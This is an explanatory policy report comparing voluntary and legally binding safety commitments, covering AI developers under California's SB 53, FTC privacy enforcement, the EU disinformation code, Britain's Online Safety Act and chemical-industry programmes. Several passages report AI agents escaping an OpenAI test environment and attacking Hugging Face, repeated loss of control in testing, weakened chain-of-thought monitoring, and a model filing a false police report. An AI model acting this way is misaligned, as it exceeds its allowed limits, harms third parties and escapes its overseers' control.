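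The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The same clause came up again in July, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The incident shows that the clause addressed a real risk, whichever reading of it was correct, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, because the agents ran on experimental models.

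### Separate documents for the law and for company policy

A company can also limit its legal exposure by choosing which promises to put in the document that the law enforces. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting that law and other regulations. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would reflect its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

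The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over a model. It sets out tiers for rating a model's capabilities in these areas. Anthropic argued that by making companies' existing transparency practices mandatory, SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning them when competition intensified. The law gives much less protection to promises in a voluntary policy. Its rule on justifying changes applies only to the framework that a company uses to comply with the law, so it didn't cover Anthropic's decision two months later to drop its promise to pause.

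OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the European Code and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the new document applied relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations.

The table compares some of the clauses in the 2025 Preparedness Framework with those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

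| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding in California) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest disaster covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Model that could remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | "High": requires strong security, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | "Tier 2": no specific safeguards |
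| Model that could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | "Tier 3": no specific safeguards |
| Loss of control | No category of its own, but OpenAI studies some related abilities | Three tiers, most of them "exploratory" |
| Manipulation of people | Excluded | Included, but without a description of any tier |
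| A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under some conditions | No equivalent clause |

The binding document requires less of OpenAI when a model is dangerous. The voluntary framework attaches specific requirements to each capability level, whereas the binding one lets OpenAI tailor its safeguards to the model "as appropriate". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. The binding document also has no counterpart to the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI defended itself in February with its interpretation of that clause, and if the same dispute arose now, it could also reply that the clause was voluntary.

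The binding document is stronger on the range of risks. It covers much smaller disasters, and it includes loss of control and manipulation, neither of which OpenAI rates under the Preparedness Framework. A company that only wanted to minimize its exposure would have had no reason to add these two difficult subjects. OpenAI most likely added them because the European Code requires its signatories to assess both. The binding document also has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because of a competitor.

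The result also shows the limits of requiring a company to cover a subject. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and describes no tiers for it. It argues that watching for influence operations after release works better than testing models beforehand, which is plausible because these operations depend on who runs them as well as on what the model can do. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for the parts about AI that improves itself. That label may be honest, since the company couldn't measure long-range autonomy reliably in February and it would have been odd to present firm tiers for it in May. But the label would also help OpenAI argue in court that the tiers were research ideas and not commitments.

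A company that keeps a voluntary policy separate from its binding framework isn't necessarily promising less. If it had only the framework, it might delete its riskiest promises, but the voluntary policy lets it keep them where employees and customers can see them. Readers learn more about the company's plans, although the state can enforce fewer of them. SB 53's rule on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, so a company that advertised a safeguard it never intended to use might be liable.

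### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project then accused it of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned any of these models a risk tier from its new Frontier Governance Framework. Their system cards didn't mention the tiers and had no sections corresponding to any of the framework's four risk categories.

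OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It said it had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as still the foundation of its approach. It added that the Frontier Governance Framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific ...". On this view, the binding document describes work OpenAI does elsewhere and doesn't create a second set of ratings. But in that document, OpenAI also identifies it as the framework California's law requires. If OpenAI didn't do what the document describes, it can't excuse the omission just by pointing to a different policy.

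The strength of the accusation depends on what OpenAI promised. Its text is looser than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to rate each new model from one to three in all four categories. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tiers for manipulation, so it couldn't have rated models from one to three in that category. It did write that it tests models before deployment to see whether they have reached a new tier, reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and publishes details of these assessments in system cards or other reports. But it never explicitly promised to publish a tier number. OpenAI could therefore argue that it assigned the tiers internally, or that assigning them wasn't practicable. Neither argument appears in the statements Forlini quotes.

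The missing tier may not matter much for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks using them. OpenAI's description of Tier 3 nearly matches its 2025 description of Critical capability word for word. Unless OpenAI has since changed the definition of Critical, a reader can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. High and Critical biological capability likewise match Tiers 2 and 3.

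Readers can't do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reported that its ability to monitor Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, had declined substantially. OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control includes models that can evade such monitoring. The decline alone wouldn't put Astra in Tier 2, because it doesn't prove that the model can evade monitoring deliberately. But if OpenAI had published a tier and its reasons, readers would know how it interpreted the result.

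If a court agreed with the Midas Project, the maximum fine would depend on how it counted violations. The maximum would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each release, and $9 million if it counted one for each missing tier in the three categories that have tiers. OpenAI exposed itself to this risk by defining tiers specific enough for outsiders to notice that the ratings were missing. Three weeks before the accusation, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stricter law, so the company wasn't simply trying to minimize its obligations.

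### The November 2026 lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in November relied mainly on laws other than California's frontier AI law. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

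Bonta's case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, broke its own internal policies, and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate protection.

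The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still become relevant. But SB 53's framework rules may not fit this case well, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly concerns released models and covers internal models only "in some cases". OpenAI might have followed the framework fully and still run the tests that led to the attack. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because the state can ask a court to make OpenAI remove a danger even if the company never promised to prevent it.

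The non-profits are asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that several practices are unlawful in themselves, including building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on AI companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a warning from Anthropic to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are evidence of danger, but the companies didn't break any promise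 by making them.

The table separates the allegations by where the duty comes from, and considers whether the company could have protected itself by saying less.

| Allegation | Where the standard comes from | Would saying less have helped the company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and test environments (state) | The company's public assurances, together with a law against misleading people | Yes |
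| OpenAI broke its internal policies (state) | The company's own rules | Yes |
| OpenAI's testing endangers the public (state) | Public nuisance law | Not much |
| OpenAI withheld information from investigators (state) | The state's subpoenas | No |
| Developing the most advanced AI is unlawful (non-profits) | Unfair competition law | Somewhat, because the companies' warnings are evidence |

The boundary between these duties isn't always sharp. To decide whether OpenAI's tests were a public nuisance, a court will need some idea of what protection would have been adequate. It has no official technical standard to consult, so it may look at what OpenAI and its competitors say they do. A strict internal policy that OpenAI ignored could then count against the company, even though the duty comes from outside the policy. Vague policies would give the court less guidance.

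The non-profits' case could discourage companies from speaking openly about risk. If executives' warnings help to persuade a judge to halt their work, a cautious lawyer will tell them to stop warning. Silence would give them only limited protection, because the plaintiffs also rely on independent experts and on actual incidents, including a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic gave its warning about insurance in a document for investors, and leaving a serious risk out of such a document can itself create legal trouble.

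As of November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the non-profits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. The attorney general's suit is at a similarly early stage. If a court accepts his claim about misleading assurances but rejects the nuisance claim, other developers will have a reason to promise less. If it accepts the nuisance claim, promising less won't protect them, and they will have to make their testing safer or persuade a court that it is already safe.

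## Online platforms whose published policies became enforceable

Internet companies have published rules for themselves since the 1990s, and governments have made some of those rules enforceable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began acting against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The European Union brought a voluntary code on disinformation into its law on online platforms, and Britain passed a law that will make the largest services enforce their own terms of service. Companies cut back their promises most clearly in the EU, where they dropped nearly a third of their commitments just before auditors were due to start checking them.

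### Privacy promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate statutes cover banks, hospitals and a few other kinds of organization, but most websites that posted privacy policies in the 1990s did so voluntarily. The FTC enforced these policies under a much older law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company that promises not to sell personal data and then sells it has deceived its customers.

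Regulators can act on even a vague promise. In 2001, the drug company Eli Lilly emailed 669 subscribers to a reminder service connected with its antidepressant Prozac, and put all their addresses in the "To" line. Lilly's privacy policy had promised only in general terms to respect visitors' privacy. The FTC interpreted this as a promise to take appropriate precautions, and argued that Lilly had broken it by failing to train and supervise the employee responsible. Lilly settled in 2002 and agreed to set up a security programme.

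If a regulator read safety frameworks this way, Developer B would gain less from promising "appropriate" testing. The regulator could compare B's tests with those a careful developer would have run, and treat a large shortfall as a broken promise.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the settlement. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order, which is 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

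Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, point out that nearly all the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts rarely ruled on them. Lawyers study the settlements to learn what the FTC expects, much as they would study court decisions. Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC has gradually built up baseline protections that apply whatever a company's policy says, some of them specific enough to resemble rules. They therefore reject the common view that the FTC merely enforces promises.

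### How privacy policies changed

For *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) collected more than a million archived policies from over 130,000 websites across two decades. The policies doubled in length over that period, and the median policy became a full school grade harder to read. The researchers also compared the policies with earlier measurements of how websites track visitors, and found that companies had consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies and the outside firms involved.

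Longer policies could reflect legal caution. A privacy policy partly lists what the company allows itself to do, so adding "we may share your data with partners" weakens the promise while lengthening the text. But policies could also have grown because companies collected more data over this period and new laws required them to explain more. Legal caution also doesn't easily explain the missing disclosures, because a company worried about being accused of deception should have mentioned its trackers.

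The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, is a better test of what happens when a law lists the subjects a policy must cover. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared 6,278 policies from before the law with their later versions. The new versions covered more subjects and were more specific on average, though some companies covered more subjects in less specific terms. So a list of compulsory subjects, such as the ten in SB 53, doesn't have to make documents vaguer overall, but it can make individual ones vaguer.

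The regulation also restricted what companies could do with data, which may explain some of the improvement. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2023) studied policies from 1996 to 2021 and found that companies reported collecting less data after 2018. But the policies still described a lot of automatic collection that users had no real way to refuse.

None of these studies can show that the threat of an FTC deception case made companies promise less. FTC enforcement applied to almost every commercial website at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar American companies that could break their privacy policies without risk.

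### From broken promises to unfair practices

The FTC has looked beyond the text of policies to deal with several kinds of weak promise. In 2009 it settled a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers to install software that tracked almost everything they did online. Sears had described the tracking accurately, but only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC considered this deceptive because most customers would never have found the description.

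The FTC has also limited companies' freedom to withdraw a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised not to rent out customers' data without their consent, but began doing so in 2003 and then rewrote its policy to permit it. The FTC argued in 2004 that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. Under this reasoning, a company could change its promise for future customers, but not for people who had already relied on it. This rule would be hard to apply to AI safety frameworks, because most of the people a framework protects never gave the developer anything in reliance on it.

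Unfairness is a separate legal test from deception and doesn't require a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. In 2005, the FTC used this test against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of stores whose weak security had exposed customers' card details, without alleging that the company had promised better security.

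In defining reasonable security, the FTC drew on practices already common in the industry, such as encrypting card data and changing default passwords. The hotel company Wyndham objected that the FTC had never published specific rules. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed the case against Wyndham to proceed, holding that the unfairness test could cover poor cybersecurity. A company in this position gains little by deleting its security promises, because it must still meet the industry norm.

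An outside norm can be too vague to enforce, though. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, ruling that the order didn't make clear what LabMD had to do. Regulators who replace a company's vague promise with their own vague standard may face the same problem, especially in AI safety, which has fewer established practices to borrow than password security did.

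### The EU's disinformation code

The European Union's code began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement with platforms and advertisers. Critics found the first version vague and hard to measure, so the signatories agreed on a much more detailed one in 2022. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, with reporting requirements for each measure. Platforms could choose which measures to sign up to.

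The code is an imperfect example of a self-authored standard. The companies helped write it, but they did so with other signatories and at the Commission's request. They then chose how much of the finished text would apply to them. This arrangement is very useful to researchers because a company that withdraws from a numbered measure can't disguise the change by rewording the measure.

In early 2025 the European Commission agreed to make the code part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the code would become a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Act, and independent auditors would check each year whether the largest platforms had kept their commitments. Before the change, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok submitted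 new lists of the measures they would accept.

Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* compared these lists with those from 2022. It added up the number of measures each of 11 services had signed up to, so a measure accepted by both Facebook and Instagram counted twice. The total fell by 31%, from 855 to 586.

| Part of the code | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Fall |
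| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | 64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | 55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | 52% |
| Keeping advertising money away from disinformation | 73 | 45 | 38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | 33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | 23% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 47 | 42 | 11% |
| Public website for reports | 154 | 139 | 10% |
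| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | 5% |
| **Total** | **855** | **586** | **31%** |

The totals are slightly uncertain. The count included 23 monitoring measures for Google's advertising business in 2022, although that part of the code has only 13. A fuller report, Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, corrected this and a few smaller figures. Its totals for each service add up to 845 in 2022 and 581 in 2025, which is still a fall of 31%.

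The headline figure understates how much the companies cut the measures that deal directly with disinformation. The last two rows and the monitoring row cover running the code itself, such as attending meetings and publishing reports. Without those three rows, the total falls from 490 to 273, or by about 44%. The count also excludes X, which had abandoned the code in May 2023, when it was still called Twitter.

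### Why the platforms cut their commitments

Politics does not seem to be the main cause of the cuts, although the timing makes it an obvious explanation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced on 7 January 2025 that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the Commission published the new lists on 22 January, two days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. If politics were the main cause, Meta should have made some of the deepest cuts. But Facebook and Instagram cut about 15% of their commitments and kept most of those on fact-checking, while each of Microsoft's three services cut about half.

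The surviving promises were not very secure. Meta added a note that it would keep its fact-checking measures under review. TikTok kept some promises on the condition that similar services did the same, although YouTube, arguably a similar service, had already dropped all of them. So politics may explain why Meta and TikTok left themselves room to withdraw, but it doesn't explain well which companies withdrew first.

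The companies mostly said that the measures they dropped didn't suit their services. This explanation is most convincing for political advertising. TikTok and Google's advertising business each dropped all 24 of their measures in that category, saying they didn't allow political advertising. Together they account for 48 of the 58 measures lost in the category. Google had announced that it would stop accepting political ads in the EU because it would struggle to identify them under a new law.

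TikTok's case is weaker, because it had banned political advertising in 2019 and still accepted all 24 measures in 2022. Democracy Reporting International points out that a platform with a ban still has to define political ads and find the ones that get through. Some of the measures dealt with those tasks. Political actors had gotten around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania.

LinkedIn's explanation was less convincing. The company said the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its level of risk, but it had rated election misinformation as a high risk in its own 2024 risk assessment. It had also listed work with outside fact-checkers among the ways it reduced that risk. LinkedIn may have wanted to continue this work without a commitment that auditors could check, which would match one of the signs of strategic weakening.

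Cost could explain which measures the platforms dropped. All of them left Commitment 27, under which they had promised to help set up and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to data. They kept most of the measures on meetings and publishing reports, which are presumably much cheaper. The companies could also argue that another vetting body was unnecessary, because by the time they left, the Digital Services Act had made national regulators responsible for vetting some researchers.

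But fact-checking cost money in 2022 as well, and the platforms still signed up. One possible reason is that breaking a commitment then had almost no consequences. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) examined all 859 pages of the platforms' first reports under the 2022 code. They scored each response from 1 for poor to 3 for good, and the average was 1.9. More than half of the measures that called for a written explanation lacked some or all of it. Asked about teaching media literacy, for instance, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time.

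Those scores measure how well the platforms reported, and a platform may have done more than it wrote down. Still, they suggest that a company could accept a measure in 2022, do little about it and suffer no real consequence. Annual audits would make that harder. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of detection rose, so promises that had placed almost no burden on a company now placed a heavy one on it, whether it kept them or broke them.

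LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several measures for users, and said that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. This complaint is fair if an auditor might interpret the terms much more strictly than the company expected. But the code specified what companies had to report for each measure, which in Democracy Reporting International's view made its commitments easier to audit than the broad duties in the Act.

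Comparing services gives mixed support to the idea that audits caused the cuts. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fell outside the Act, cut only 9% of their commitments, less than Facebook and Instagram, which belong to the same company. But that difference amounts to a handful of measures, and the messaging apps had accepted far fewer measures to begin with. Microsoft's advertising business made the deepest cuts, at 57%, although the Commission had not designated it as one of the very large platforms that need annual audits.

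The approaching audits best explain when the platforms cut measures, while cost and poor fit better explain which ones they cut. No one has checked whether the platforms mainly dropped measures on which they had reported badly. Researchers could check this by matching the 2023 scores with the 2025 withdrawals. If most of the dropped measures had scored 1, the withdrawals would have reduced what the platforms promised much more than what they did.

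Dropping a measure also doesn't free a very large platform from the Act, which still requires it to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. Democracy Reporting International, a signatory of the code, says a platform that declines a measure must show that its alternative works at least as well. Google said it had other ways to help users judge accuracy but didn't list them in its submission. The Commission can ask for that list and could penalize Google under the Act if the alternatives proved inadequate. California's attorney general has no similar duty to enforce when a developer removes a test from its framework.

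### Terms of service in the United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act also imposes duties that apply whatever a company has promised, but these mainly cover illegal content and the protection of children. For most other content, the Act requires the largest services to follow their own rules.

The UK government originally planned to make these services deal with some content that was legal but harmful to adults. It dropped this plan in November 2022, and its *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* presented the change as a boost for free speech. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported concerns that the original plan would lead platforms to remove legitimate posts to avoid heavy fines. Under the new plan, each platform, rather than the state, would decide which legal posts were unacceptable, and the law would require it to apply its own rules.

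A government that sets a minimum level of protection against lawful speech has to say which lawful speech is harmful, and a future government could use the same power against its critics. This is a serious reason to let the company set the standard. The argument is weaker for AI safety frameworks, because requiring a developer to test whether its model can help build a biological weapon doesn't restrict what anyone may say. It is stronger for behaviour specifications, which partly determine what opinions and information a model offers.

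Some free-speech campaigners also disliked the new plan. Open Rights Group's *Changes to Online Safety Bill embed power of tech companies* objected that the state would now be enforcing the rules of private companies, which could restrict whatever they liked as long as they told their users. Carnegie UK's *OSB Harms to Adults Amendments Briefing Note* (2023) instead criticized ministers for dropping the requirement that platforms assess the risk of harm to adults, and said the ministers hadn't explained how a risk assessment threatened free speech.

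Under the final Act, a service may not remove a post or ban a user unless its terms allow it, with exceptions for matters such as illegal content. But if its terms prohibit a type of content, it must enforce that rule consistently. A platform that deletes its rule against insulting women therefore escapes the duty to remove such insults, but also loses much of its freedom to remove them when advertisers complain. An AI developer with a weak framework faces no similar restriction, since it can always run a test it never promised.

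The Act also requires terms to be detailed enough for users to be reasonably certain whether the service would be justified in removing a particular post. But a platform can meet this requirement with a very permissive rule. "We remove insults only if they include a threat of violence" is clear, easy to enforce and much weaker than many existing rules.

### Meta's changes and the "no rolling back" clause

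This gap became a practical concern in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, loosen several rules on what users could post, and stop searching proactively for some kinds of violation. On 24 January, the Online Safety Act Network, which represents more than 70 British campaign groups and experts, wrote to ministers to warn that nothing in the Act would stop Meta from doing the same in Britain. The letter, quoted in the Network's *Meta's rollback of protections for users*, criticised the previous government for "a kind of complacency that existing terms of service protections were immutable".

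Ministers had relied on the platforms' existing terms. While the bill was in Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords that the major platforms already prohibited much of the harmful content and that the problem was poor enforcement. But a prohibition could no longer be enforced once a platform removed it from its terms.

A minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025) that Meta was not introducing its weaker rules in Britain "at this stage". Meta's representative told a parliamentary committee that the company had been suppressing mainstream conversations too aggressively and wanted to make fewer mistakes, and that standards "continuously evolve". The episode shows that the British law left Meta free to weaken its rules. It is poor evidence that the law made Meta do so, because the changes started in the United States and the representative explained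 them in terms of free expression and public opinion.

In March 2025, the Online Safety Act Network's *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill Committee call for evidence* set out the campaigners' two proposed amendments. One, a "no rolling back" clause, would have required services to give British users "an equivalent or greater level of protection" than their terms had provided on 26 October 2023, the day the Online Safety Act became law. The other would have required terms to give users "adequate protection" from certain kinds of harmful content.

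The campaigners chose a date 17 months in the past, so companies couldn't weaken the terms they had then. This avoided a weakness of the EU's approach, where platforms knew audits were coming and could trim their commitments beforehand. The clause would also have let each platform keep rules suited to its service, without requiring ministers to write a list of harmful but legal content.

It would also have treated companies unequally. A platform with strict terms in October 2023 would have had to keep them indefinitely, while a rival with loose terms would not have had to tighten them. Twitter had already relaxed some of its rules by then. Companies that expected similar laws elsewhere might have concluded that generous promises were dangerous, which is another example of the ratchet effect. Regulators would also have had to decide whether a rewritten set of rules gave as much overall protection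 as the old one, and Zhu's work on AI frameworks suggests that such comparisons require considerable judgement.

The second amendment would have dealt with the unequal treatment by creating an external baseline. But "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and the free-speech objection still applies in full, because someone would have to decide how much protection from legal content is enough.

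Neither amendment seems to have got far. The Network said in its submission that ministers hadn't answered its letters. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the Act "unsatisfactory" in January, but according to Silicon UK's *Technology Secretary Calls Online Safety Act ‘Unsatisfactory’*, he didn't commit to changing it. In July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, published a detailed description of services' duties under the section the campaigners had wanted to amend, and it contains no duty to maintain the protections of October 2023.

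### Ofcom's draft guidance

Ofcom's *Volume 4* (2026) is a consultation on how the largest services should write and apply their terms. The draft guidance recommends plain English that the youngest permitted user can understand, and enough detail for users to judge whether a post breaks the rules. It also recommends regular checks that different moderators reach the same decision in similar cases. Companies don't have to follow the guidance if they comply with the Online Safety Act in another way, but Ofcom will take it into account when considering enforcement.

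Ofcom distinguishes between a platform's public rules and the more detailed instructions the platform gives its moderators. The two should be consistent, so that no removal is justified under one but not the other. But Ofcom doesn't want platforms to publish every detail, because people who knew exactly what triggers a removal could stay just within the limit. AI developers have a similar reason to keep some details of their safeguards private, and under Ofcom's approach they could do so as long as their internal instructions were consistent with their public rules.

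The draft guidance calls only for platforms to communicate changes to their terms clearly, though it also suggests logging the changes and retraining moderators. A platform wouldn't have to justify dropping a protection, so the British rules are weaker than SB 53 in this respect.

Clear communication also depends on people reading it, and few do. In a survey that Ofcom cites, only 19% of internet users said they had ever needed to look at a social media service's terms. Ofcom has also found that some terms take up to 64 minutes to read. Most users are therefore unlikely to notice when a platform weakens a rule, or to reward one that keeps it. Journalists and campaigners may notice, as they did with Meta, but they can't force the company to reverse the change.

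Ofcom published the guidance as a draft, with responses due by 2 October 2026, so it is too early to know how these duties will affect what platforms promise. The EU's experience suggests watching the period before enforcement begins. Ofcom published its register of the largest services on the same day, and those companies now know that they will have to enforce whatever their terms prohibit. Researchers could save the current terms and compare them with the versions in force when the duties start. They could also compare the changes with those at slightly smaller services not on the register, a kind of comparison that isn't possible for the FTC's privacy cases.

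## Field studies of voluntary environmental programmes and self-set targets

Researchers can measure pollution, so they know more about what companies do after making environmental promises than after making promises about privacy or AI safety. Since the late 1980s, thousands of companies have joined voluntary programmes for cleaner production, and many have set their own targets for cutting emissions. In the best-studied programme that let companies check themselves, members cut pollution no faster than similar companies outside it. Some, but not all, programmes with outside checks did better. Companies usually meet the targets they keep reporting on, but they stop reporting on many targets before anyone learns the result.

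### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Suppose the members of a programme cut their emissions by 30% over five years, while other companies cut theirs by 10%. The programme may have caused the difference, or companies that had already ordered cleaner equipment may have joined because membership would cost them nothing extra. Conversely, a useful programme may look useless if companies with old, dirty plants join to protect their reputations.

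One way to reduce the problem is to compare each member with non-members of similar size in the same industry. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census data to make this comparison for two American climate programmes. The method accounts only for differences that appear in the data, and a census doesn't record whether a chief executive cares about the climate.

Researchers can also compare each plant with its own past, which removes the effect of any difference between plants that stays constant over time. This comparison can still mislead if companies tend to join just as their pollution was about to change anyway. A third method, instrumental variables, relies on something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on its pollution. For example, a recruiter for the programme might happen to live near some companies and not others. Good instruments are rare,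 and nobody can fully test the assumption that they affect pollution only through membership.

These corrections matter because the effects are usually small enough that a modest bias could create or hide them. A 2007 article in Resources, a magazine about environmental policy, reported effects between zero and 28% across a set of case studies, and no more than 10% for energy programmes.

### Responsible Care

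The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public distrusts.

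Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. For instance, they required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose the size of the reduction. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

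Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

US law requires factories to report their releases of many toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these facilities, and 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

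Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join the programme, as were those that made little besides chemicals, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want. A polluting company could join and look much like a clean one. If someone sued it after an accident, it could also argue that it had followed accepted practice.

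The industry began cutting its emissions more quickly after 1990, but nearly all the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. After allowing for differences such as size, King and Lenox estimated that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2.

They also found that members improved more slowly relative to similar facilities, but this result is less certain. When they compared each company with its own past, the estimate pointed in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. That comparison relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little data. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. It is safer to conclude that membership didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

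Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables and a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and reached a more negative conclusion. Across 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme.

The same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds, a very different result from the one for pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while toxic releases mostly harm other people. Members would then have had stronger reasons to use what they learned from each other about preventing explosions than to cut pollution. Together, the two results suggest that sharing good practice can help, and that it works better when companies already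 want the result.

### Who joins when a programme can expel its members

If Responsible Care attracted dirty companies because it didn't expel them, programmes that do expel members should attract cleaner ones. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 with more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper, whose trade associations ran four different programmes. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

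This fits the signalling argument for penalties, since a careless company gains less from joining if it is likely to be publicly expelled. But four programmes are very few, and they differed in other ways, including their industries and their requirements for members. Lenox presents the explanation as speculation.

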